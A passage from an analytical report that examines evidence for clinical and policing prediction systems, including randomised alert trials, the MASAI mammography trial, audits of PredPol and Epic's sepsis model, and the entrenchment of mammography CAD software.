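The result is more believable because of where the reduction in deaths occurred. About a tenth of patients had tracings risky enough to trigger a warning, and among them the risk of death was 31% lower. The cardiologist Topol estimates this as 7 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, or 56 fewer among the roughly 800 such patients in each group. The overall fall of 0.7 percentage points among 8,000 patients also comes to 56 deaths. So virtually the whole benefit occurred in patients whose doctors got a warning, as we would expect if the warnings caused it. Lin and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, unlike the split between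 teaching and non-teaching hospitals in the kidney trial.

It is less clear how the warnings saved lives. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and their death rate from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. But that accounts for only about 2 of the 7 deaths prevented per 100 patients, so most of the prevented deaths would have had other causes. The software's scores may have worked as a general sign of danger, since they also predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer.

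Topol compares the effect favourably with that of statins, the cholesterol drugs. An effect that large from a warning message needs a second trial, preferably by researchers with no financial interest in the software. Thirteen of the people behind this trial could profit if the software is used outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

The closest thing to a second trial tested a different alert, which looked for hearts that pump weakly. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, 4.3% of patients with the alert and 4.5% of those without it died within 30 days, which was not a significant difference. The alert helped doctors find more weak hearts. Taj and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers changed the main outcome and updated the trial's registration after collecting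 the data. This trial does not contradict the first trial's mortality result, because it had a different purpose and a shorter follow-up.

### MASAI and the "12% reduction"

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

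The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next scheduled one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio is 0.88, which news reports presented as a 12% reduction. For example, Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) states that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction in the rate of interval cancers".

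The trial does not support that claim. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The difference is about 82 interval cancers compared with 93. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Researchers use this design when the new method has another advantage, such as lower cost. They first choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept, and the new method passes if the whole confidence interval stays within it. In MASAI the margin was 20%:

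largest acceptable rate: 1.76 × 1.20 ≈ 2.11 interval cancers per 1,000

highest rate within the 95% interval: 1.76 × 1.18 ≈ 2.08 interval cancers per 1,000

The AI narrowly passed the trial. The results don't rule out a 15% rise in missed cancers, which some readers may consider unacceptable, but they make a small improvement more likely than a rise of that size.

The trial did find a significant difference in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This is good evidence that radiologists found more cancers with the software, but sensitivity can rise without a matching fall in missed cancers:

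sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, judging by the published rates. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, despite the 80 or so extra cancers found at screening. Many of those extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the whole gain in sensitivity, because the gain appeared for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

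The strongest argument for the software is that it reduced radiologists' reading workload, by 44% according to Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain. About the same share of healthy women got a false alarm in both groups. A screening programme short of radiologists therefore has a good reason to adopt the system even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Miranda Gómez also notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, so a clinic with less experienced staff might get different results.

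### Why some alerts helped

Accuracy alone doesn't explain which systems worked. The Thai sepsis model was clearly more accurate than the usual warning scores, but the typical patient got antibiotics after 46 minutes instead of 50. The department already gave antibiotics quickly, so a better alert could save little time.

A more promising explanation is that the successful systems gave staff information they lacked. A doctor can't see a 90-day risk of death in a heart tracing, whereas the kidney alert repeated a blood result already in the chart. The kidney alert also appeared far more often. Its software generated about 38 alerts per patient, including silent ones, while the Taiwanese system warned doctors about one patient in ten.

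Results also depend on whether staff can do anything useful in response. Acute kidney injury has no proven general treatment, and the alert offered no advice specific to the patient. Wilson later tried alerts for patients taking medicines that could further damage their kidneys. Zoler (2022) reports in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that doctors in this randomised trial of more than 5,000 people stopped more of the risky medicines, and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. In an American sepsis trial that Taj and colleagues reviewed, the software alerted a pharmacist as well as the doctor. Patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3, and typically spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

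These explanations fit the results, but they come from a handful of trials of very different systems, and it is easy to find a pattern once the results are known. SCREEN fits poorly, since its alert also relied on signs that nurses had already recorded. A direct test would keep the prediction the same and randomly vary who receives it or what advice comes with it. This need not cost much, since in the kidney trial the hospitals' ordinary record system automatically found the patients, randomised them and showed or hid the alerts.

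## Audits of what systems predicted and what staff did

Most cities and hospitals that buy a prediction system never run a trial of it, but many keep records of what it predicted and what staff did next. An auditor can use those records to check whether the predictions were right, whether staff already knew what was predicted, and whether they acted on it. An audit can't measure the system's effect, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the system. But if the predictions were wrong or nobody used them, the system can hardly deserve credit for a good outcome. For example, if a city's officers never look at the software's maps, the software didn't cause a fall in crime there.

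A favourable audit is weaker evidence. In several of the hospital trials, staff changed what they did and patients fared no better.

### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Geolitica, known as PredPol until 2021, sold crime prediction software to police departments across the United States. The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, compared the software's predictions for 25 February to 18 December 2018 with the city's crime reports, and explained its method in *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

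Each prediction named a type of crime, a police shift of just over 11 hours and a box about 500 feet (150 metres) on each side. The Markup counted a prediction as correct if police had a report of that type of crime in that box during that shift. It enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, a change that favours the software. It also left out 129 predictions whose boxes officers had visited, because an officer's presence might have prevented the crime. Of the remaining 23,631 predictions, fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) were correct. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

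These percentages make the software look worse than it was. It made 80 predictions a day, while police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the period, or about one a day. Even if each of those crimes had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4%. The software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, which is a fairer measure of its performance.

The software predicted 20 of 139 robberies and assaults, or 14%. Its boxes for these crimes covered roughly 2% of Plainfield's six or so square miles at any one time, so randomly placed boxes would have caught about 2% of them. For these crimes, the software seems to have done better than The Markup's description of it as "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" suggests. It also caught 7% of burglaries, against roughly 3% for random boxes, but that 7% was only eight burglaries.

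Beating random boxes is a low standard because crime clusters in a few places and officers usually know where. The Markup didn't test whether a simple map of past crimes would have done as well. Police in Elgin, Illinois, had also used the software, and their chief wrote in a master's thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

The best reason not to credit Geolitica's software is that Plainfield's police hardly used it. Officers visited about one in every 184 boxes it flagged, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," Captain David Guarino said in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). A former Plainfield sergeant wrote in a testimonial on Geolitica's website that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes, but the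 patrol records don't support his account, and The Markup couldn't reach him.

### Patrol records in Los Angeles

Los Angeles police used PredPol's predictions much more. The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examined PredPol and a second programme, LASER. Under LASER, the department sent officers to zones with a history of gun crime and kept lists of people it called chronic offenders.

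Officers' recorded time in PredPol's boxes rose 41% in 2018, to 28,264 hours, and vehicle-related crime fell by 3%, but the department's two systems for recording those hours gave very different figures. One showed 3,877 hours for the Devonshire division and 9 for Harbor, while the other showed 901 and 373. One system relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and left, and the other tracked their cars by satellite. The inspector general's office couldn't reconcile the two, so it dropped further analysis of how patrol hours related to crime.

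Satellite records for January 2019 show that about 74% of 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes lasted less than a minute, so officers were probably driving through on most visits. The two boxes with the most recorded time contained police facilities.

Officers spent about 1,293 hours in the boxes that month, roughly two hours a day in each of the city's 21 divisions. In the earlier Los Angeles trial, they spent more than ten hours a day in the algorithm's boxes. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that everyday use involved about a fifth as much patrolling. So even if the trial's claimed 7.4% reduction in crime was right, the city shouldn't expect the same benefit from routine use.

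LASER's records had similar problems. Empty, parked police cars accounted for 51% of the hours recorded in its zones in 2018. The department counted these hours because an empty police car may still deter crime. But three zones contained police facilities, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of the city's total.

Violent crime fell by 5% in the LASER zones and by 4% elsewhere in the same divisions. In seven divisions the zones did better than their surroundings, and in six they did the same or worse. The timing doesn't suggest an effect either. In the first quarter of 2018, patrol hours were 23% higher than a year earlier and violent crime was 2% lower. In the last quarter, patrol hours were 17% lower and violent crime was 9% lower.

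The inspector general's office also found that the lists of people often led to little action. Two of the eight divisions its staff visited did nothing to follow up on the people they had listed. When officers elsewhere tried to find someone on a list, they failed about 70% of the time.

Justice & Security Strategies, the research firm that helped design LASER, had made a much stronger claim. It wrote that the programme had "succeeded in reducing homicides in Newton by 56%". Homicides in Newton, the first division to use LASER, had fallen from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The firm also compared violent crime there with 18 other divisions and found a significant fall only in Newton. This comparison is better evidence than the homicide count alone, but Newton had the largest fall in violent crime of any division that year, and the largest fall in a group is usually partly due to chance.

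The review doesn't show that either programme failed. When the recorded hours are mostly errors and parked cars, they are a poor measure of how much policing a place received, so even a real effect would be hard to find. The police department ended LASER soon afterwards. Its spokesman called the data "inconsistent", according to Government Technology.

### Epic's sepsis model and the doctors' suspicions

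Hospitals keep better records than police patrols do, so an auditor can check whether an alert was right and whether it came before doctors had noticed the problem themselves. The best-studied example is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals used.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an area under the curve of 0.63. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. (It is not the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, although MedCity News (2021) described it that way.)

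At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 18% of all patients but only a third of those with sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. In just 7% of sepsis cases, the model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time, which is when an alert could have helped most.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it can't change the area under the curve, which covers every possible threshold. Epic had reported better accuracy partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't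 wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

A second Michigan study examined when the model made its correct predictions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays and repeatedly recalculated the model's accuracy, each time counting only the scores from before a particular event:

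| Scores counted | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before doctors ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

Doctors usually order a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, because they already suspect a serious infection. The signs of suspicion in the last row also include orders for antibiotics, fluids and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in severe illness. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its output partly reflected the doctors' own suspicion.

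The score also drops because less information is available about a patient early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that didn't use doctors' orders. Its score fell from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before any sign of suspicion, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the drop for Epic's model may be due to having less information. Either way, Epic's model couldn't pick out sepsis patients before their doctors began to suspect sepsis, so it is hard to credit it with earlier treatment at that hospital.

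### What has changed in Epic's model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the first version's main weakness seems largely fixed.

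*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly similar results from a Massachusetts hospital group, where the new version ran during 198,494 visits without anyone seeing its scores. It scored 0.89 overall and did about as well before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. It scored 0.75 before the first lactate order, but this drop is hard to interpret because that analysis seems to cover a sicker mix of patients.

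However, the overall score of 0.89 makes the new version look better than it is. Two-thirds of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' study were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and most of them were easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the score was 0.75. The two Michigan studies covered only people in hospital, so comparing their 0.62 or 0.63 with 0.89 would exaggerate the improvement.

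False alarms also remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the new version flagged at the four health systems did not have sepsis. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. Neither of the new studies measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues (2023), in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after staff began receiving alerts based on the old version. They warn that Cull's team identified patients from billing codes and that staff may have begun to detect milder cases. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model*, the May 2026 preprint that reported far fewer deaths among all inpatients, has the problems described earlier.

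### When a successful prediction looks wrong

The main objection to audits of accuracy is that a system that prevents harm makes its own predictions look false. Suppose a hospital's software flags 100 patients, each with a 30% risk of death. Doctors give all of them a treatment that halves the risk:

deaths without treatment: 100 × 0.30 = 30

deaths with treatment: 100 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 15

If software correctly forecasts that 30 of 100 patients will die without treatment, and its alerts lead staff to give treatment that saves 15 of them, the other 15 will still die. An auditor who compares those 15 deaths with the forecast of 30 could wrongly conclude that the software doubles the true risk. The death count alone can't rule out that conclusion, because 15 patients would also have died if the true risk had been 15% and the treatment had done nothing.

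This mistake can harm patients if the hospital retrains the software on the new records. The software will then estimate a 15% risk for similar patients. If it flags only risks above 20%, doctors will no longer get a warning about these patients. If the doctors then stop giving the extra treatment, 30 of the next 100 such patients will die.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They point out that the better a model and the treatment work, the faster the model seems to deteriorate, and that refitting it to new data may not be the best response. They recommend including the treatment in the model, so that it can distinguish patients who were never in danger from those whom doctors rescued.

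In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid and colleagues estimated how large the problem could be. They used records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would happen if doctors acted on a model's predictions. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after a single retraining. Using one model could also spoil the data for training another. In the simulation, a model that predicted deaths was 8% to 15% less specific if it was trained after doctors had begun to use a kidney injury model.

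These losses are simulated, and their size depends on how well the treatment works and how often doctors follow the advice. The distortion is probably smaller for most real alerts. The warnings in the Taiwanese heart-tracing trial cut the risk of death among high-risk patients by 31%, an unusually large effect. If such patients had a 30% risk of death without the warnings and the model forecast this correctly, about 21% would have died with the warnings, so the forecast would look too high but still useful. An accurate model would look no better than a coin toss only if treatment lowered the riskiest patients' risk to about the same level as everyone else's.

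The first version of Epic's model can't be defended by arguing that doctors responded to its alerts so well that the flagged patients never developed sepsis. Kamran and colleagues note that the model did about as well in an earlier study that left out hospital stays in which it could have triggered alerts.

### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

The opposite error makes a harmful system look accurate. Suppose the software predicts a 60% risk of death for each of 100 patients whose true risk with full treatment is 30%. Their doctors conclude that intensive treatment is futile and withhold it, and 60 patients die. An auditor would find the forecast exactly right, although it led to 30 extra deaths.

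*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) describes the conditions under which using a model harms patients while its predictions stay accurate. One example is a model that predicts how long cancer patients will live. Doctors might withhold radiotherapy from patients with a poor forecast, but those patients may have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy. They would then die early, as predicted, and the model would still separate short survivors from long ones.

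Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model's predicted risks match the actual outcomes both before and after doctors start to use it, then using it has changed nothing, and it is useless for deciding on treatment. In the first example, if 30 of the 100 flagged patients had died, as forecast, the treatment would have saved nobody. A hospital that checks only whether the forecasts still match the deaths could mistake this failure for success.

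A milder version of the problem affects tests of sepsis alerts. Researchers often count a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a case the software predicted correctly. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no rise in sepsis rates after the hospitals adopted the new version, which suggests the effect was small. The silent test in Massachusetts is better evidence, because nobody there could react to the scores.

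Police predictions can be self-fulfilling, because officers who spend more time in an area flagged by the system may record more crime there. The risk is clearest for drug possession, which police usually discover themselves. It is lower for burglary, which victims normally report.

### Whether prevention could explain Plainfield's figures

If officers had regularly patrolled the boxes in Plainfield, they might have prevented the predicted crimes that did not occur, and the low success rate would be weak evidence that the predictions were poor. The Los Angeles trial may show this effect. In one division, the algorithm's boxes contained a smaller share of crimes when officers patrolled them, though the difference could be due to chance. An auditor who saw only the days with patrols might have underrated the algorithm.

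But Plainfield's officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 boxes, and The Markup excluded those from its analysis. Even if every visit had prevented a crime of the predicted type, counting those predictions as correct would still leave the success rate under 1%.

Unrecorded patrols wouldn't explain the figures either, although the former sergeant's testimonial raises the possibility that officers made them in many boxes. To raise the success rate to 5%, those patrols would have had to prevent about 1,100 crimes in ten months, more than three times as many as the police recorded for those types of crime. Preventing that many is very unlikely in a city of 54,000 people.

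The objection is stronger in Los Angeles, where officers drove through PredPol boxes thousands of times a month. If no crime occurred in a box, the software could have been wrong or the patrols could have deterred the crime, and a count of correct predictions wouldn't distinguish the two. The police could separate them by withholding a random share of each day's boxes from officers and counting crimes in both groups. The withheld boxes would show how accurate the predictions were, and the difference between the groups would show how much crime the patrols prevented inside the boxes. Hospitals can do the same by hiding a random share of alerts, as the American kidney trial did, though this is harder to justify when doctors already trust the alerts than when nobody has tested them.

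## How credited success keeps systems in place

The longer doctors trust an alert, the harder it becomes to test it by hiding it from some of them. This is one form of entrenchment, in which a system becomes hard to remove because money, routines or rules depend on it. Long use alone doesn't show entrenchment, since people also keep systems that help. Stronger evidence would be that a system stayed in use after good studies found no benefit, along with signs of what kept it there. The best-documented case is an early kind of software for reading mammograms.

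### Computer-aided detection for mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) came into use before deep learning. The software marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, and radiologists were supposed to read the image themselves before looking at the marks. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system, from R2 Technology, in 1998. The company said its software could catch up to 20,500 more cancers for every 100,000 that screening already found, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001).

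Early support for CAD came from laboratory tests on selected mammograms, which measured whether the software marked the cancers. In a clinic, a radiologist also has to pick out the useful mark from all the others. Even on optimistic assumptions, radiologists had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer.

In 2000, Congress established coverage for computer-aided detection (CAD) under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare raised its payment in 2002. From March 2003 it paid an extra $19.13 per mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

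CAD use is usually said to have then risen from 5% of screening mammograms in 2003 to 83% in 2012. These figures count only digital mammograms read with CAD, so part of the rise came from clinics switching from film to digital. Among Medicare patients, CAD use had already grown from 4.8% in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*. It then rose from 39% in 2004 to 74% in 2008, based on the counts in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010).

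In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published the first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary clinics. It covered 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the share of women without cancer who correctly got a negative result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Radiologists there found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adopting CAD and 4.20 after. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so that rise could easily be due to chance.

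Supporters of CAD had evidence too. In Gromet's study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008), a single radiologist caught more cancers with CAD and called back only slightly more women for further tests. In an English randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. This was good evidence that CAD could replace a second reader. But the trial had no group with a single reader working without CAD, the usual arrangement in the United States, so it was much weaker evidence that American clinics gained anything by adding CAD.

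Fenton's team went on to analyse 1.6 million mammograms from seven states. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reports that they again found more false alarms with CAD and similar sensitivity for invasive cancer. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues published a comparison of digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009:

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
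|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In-situ cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The study was observational, and clinics may have used CAD more on difficult images. Lehman's team adjusted for the women's age, breast density and time since their last mammogram, among other factors. After adjustment, the upper end of the 95% interval was a gain in sensitivity of about one percentage point, far below what R2 had suggested. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways, sensitivity was lower with CAD. The researchers advise caution about that result because it comes from a subgroup.

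By one estimate, CAD cost more than $400 million a year. The ASCO Post describes a study that attributed about $279 million in Medicare costs to CAD. Of that, $163 million was fees, and the rest paid for further tests and for treating in-situ cancers.

Clinics kept using the software anyway. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used it in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. John Keen, who led the research, had expected a decline. He and his colleagues suggest that radiologists found CAD useful for spotting tiny calcium deposits, and that some did not know of the negative studies or did not accept them.

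Insurers were also slow to act. UnitedHealthcare considered cutting its payments in October 2007 but postponed the decision a month later, according to headlines listed in Yee's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). When Lehman's results came out, Fenton argued in an editorial that Medicare should stop covering CAD (Imaging Technology News, 2015).

Separate payment ended in 2017, but the official explanation was not that the software had failed. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), a guide from the American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes, says that clinics now typically used CAD with mammography. The new codes therefore combined the two, "reflecting the current standard of care". AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* calculated that Medicare's total fee for a screening mammogram fell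 slightly as a result. (UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution on AI in mammography* dates the end of Medicare payment to 2018. Medicare kept its own code numbers for a while, but EmblemHealth (2016) explains that it changed their descriptions to match in 2017.)

The merger led at least one insurer to start paying for CAD. Under Kaiser Permanente's *Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) for Mammography* (2016), the company's health plan in Washington state refused to pay extra for CAD before 2017, but agreed to pay from 2017 because the basic code included it. The codes in *Breast Imaging* (2026), a billing guide from the mammography machine maker Hologic, still cover CAD "when performed", so a clinic no longer earns more by using the software.

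None of this is a verdict on current products. The deep-learning software in Sweden's MASAI trial did help radiologists find more cancers.

### Belief and payment

The timing of CAD's spread fits the arrival of new payments better than it fits belief in the technology. Three years after federal approval, clinics still used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. AuntMinnie's *CAD technology begins to make good on its promise* reports that buyers doubted the technology, partly because of its cost, until new payments made it viable for centres doing at least 20 mammograms a day. At the 2003 Medicare fee, 20 mammograms a day over 250 working days would bring in about $96,000 a year.

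Radiologists' own opinions point the same way. Ridley (2010), in *Many radiologists favor double reading over mammo CAD*, describes a survey of 257 radiologists from 2006 and 2007, led by Tracy Onega. About 64% used CAD for more than half of their screening mammograms, and fewer than 5% had a second radiologist read that many. Yet they had more faith in the second radiologist, as the full results in *Radiologists' Perceptions of Computer Aided Detection Versus Double Reading for Mammography Interpretation* show:

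| Radiologists who agreed that it… | CAD | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Improves cancer detection | 55% | 74% |
| Improves profitability | 44% | 2% |
| Takes too much time | 16% | 71% |
| Protects against malpractice suits | 12% | 36% |

Time clearly mattered as well as money. Fear of lawsuits looks less important than some accounts suggest, since few radiologists thought CAD protected them.

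Britain provides a rough comparison group. In 2005 none of the National Health Service's 97 breast screening units used CAD, and they would have received no fee for each use, according to AuntMinnie's *Jury is still out on U.K. CAD utilization*. The service still didn't replace the second reader with CAD after a randomised English trial had supported doing so. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, cite an analysis in which the replacement would have cost an extra £227 to £590 per 1,000 women. So CAD spread where clinics earned a fee for using it, but not in Britain, even with a favourable trial. However, Britain also already used two readers, and most of its units still used film.

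Belief in the technology mattered most at the beginning, because it helped win coverage from Congress. According to Fenton in Health Imaging, manufacturers lobbied for that coverage, and members may have feared appearing to deny women an advance in cancer screening. Congress had also abolished its own technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to judge the evidence.

Payment explains less well why clinics kept the software. By 2015 Medicare's fee had dropped to about $7, yet the share of facilities with CAD hardly changed. Many private insurers, however, paid over $20. By then clinics had bought the equipment, and more than half of the radiologists in an earlier survey believed it helped. Most likely, hope for a benefit led to the fee, the fee caused most of the spread, and habit and belief mattered more later. Digital machines also made CAD easier to add. Nobody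 can measure these influences separately, because Medicare introduced the fee nationwide at once and left no American comparison group.

### Learning from the wrong successes

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use the term "superstitious learning" for when organisations repeat actions that preceded a success but didn't cause it. This is especially likely when results are good whatever the organisation does, because then almost any routine seems to work. If all 66 large US police agencies in the 2026 homicide figures had bought a useless tool that January, about three-quarters would have seen an apparent success.

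Atlanta decided to expand PredPol after crime fell in two trial zones. This suggests that a favourable headline figure can lead to a bigger contract, though Atlanta at least had other zones for comparison, which most buyers don't.

Individual users can also wrongly credit a system based on their own experience. In a small study that Masud and colleagues reviewed, five radiologists read 267 cases with and without CAD. Using CAD changed their confidence in 22% of cases, usually raising it, but changed their conclusions in only 2%. A radiologist who sees the software mark a cancer she has already found may feel that it works, even though it has added nothing.

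Success credited to a system can also lead others to buy it. Police chiefs looking for a product could read the Plainfield sergeant's doubtful testimonial on Geolitica's website, or CrimeSolutions' mistaken account of the Los Angeles trial. It is hard to show that either persuaded anyone, because cities rarely explain their purchases in enough detail.

### Skills and missing comparison groups

Staff can come to depend on a tool even if it adds little. Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which an organisation becomes so practised at an inferior method that a better one seems worse when anyone tries it. Mammography offers only weak evidence of this. Onega told Ridley that double reading had declined while CAD spread, but American clinics had never used double reading consistently, so CAD may not have displaced much.

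Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards, though the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. If the doctors' skills did decline, a hospital that switched the AI off would see detection fall and might treat the whole fall as a measure of the AI's benefit, when part of it was due to skills doctors had lost through using the AI.

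The loss of a comparison group is the mechanism with the firmest basis, because it follows from arithmetic. A study is most precise when half of its patients have the system and half do not. With an uneven split, the same precision takes more patients:

patients needed = patients needed with an even split × 0.25 ÷ (share with the system × share without it)

Fenton's team estimated in 2007 that a reliable study of CAD's sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software. By 2016 only about 8% of digital facilities lacked it. If those facilities performed 8% of mammograms, the study would need about 2.5 million. They probably also differed from other facilities in ways that a larger sample would not correct for. Lehman's team could make its comparison only because it used records from years when many radiologists still worked without CAD.

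### Police departments that dropped their software

Los Angeles is the main counterexample, because it ended both programmes its inspector general had reviewed. The police department stopped LASER in April 2019, a month after the review appeared. The review clearly contributed to that decision, although it had not shown that LASER failed. Local campaigners had also opposed the programme for years as unfair to Black and Latino residents.

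The department ended PredPol in April 2020. Police chief Michel Moore cited its cost, because the pandemic had cut into the city's budget. He did not say the software had failed, though the inspector general's doubts may have made it easier to drop.

Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018. Superintendent John Phillips explained to the Financial Times that the software had a good record of predicting where crime would occur, but that it was harder to show that the force had used its predictions to reduce crime. In California, the Palo Alto police said they had got no value from PredPol, and Mountain View described its results as mixed. Plainfield dropped it because officers hardly used it. Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to try predictive policing, banned it in 2020, mainly over concerns about racial bias.

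Chicago took longer to drop its list of people at risk of gun violence. After the first version received an unfavourable evaluation, the police kept revising the model behind it and eventually scored almost 400,000 people. They argued, correctly, that the evaluation covered an outdated version. The department abandoned the model in November 2019, more than three years after the evaluation appeared, and the city's inspector general listed unreliable scores among the model's problems.

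These cases show that entrenchment is not inevitable, though they are not a fair sample, since a city that quietly renews its contract seldom makes the news. Financial incentives probably matter a great deal. Police departments had to pay for prediction software out of their own budgets, while mammography clinics earned money each time they used CAD. Houston's red-light cameras also brought in money, and it took a referendum to remove them.

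### Keeping a comparison group after launch

An organisation can prevent some of these problems by planning the comparison before everyone has the system. The easiest way is often to introduce it in stages, as Kaiser did with its hospital alert. If that alert saves lives, the delay of almost two and a half years harmed patients at the last hospitals, although Kaiser's training teams couldn't have reached every hospital at once anyway. Staging also can't show whether a benefit lasts, because no comparison group remains once the last site has the system. San Francisco could have chosen the order of its last 300 plate readers at random with little more than some inconvenience.

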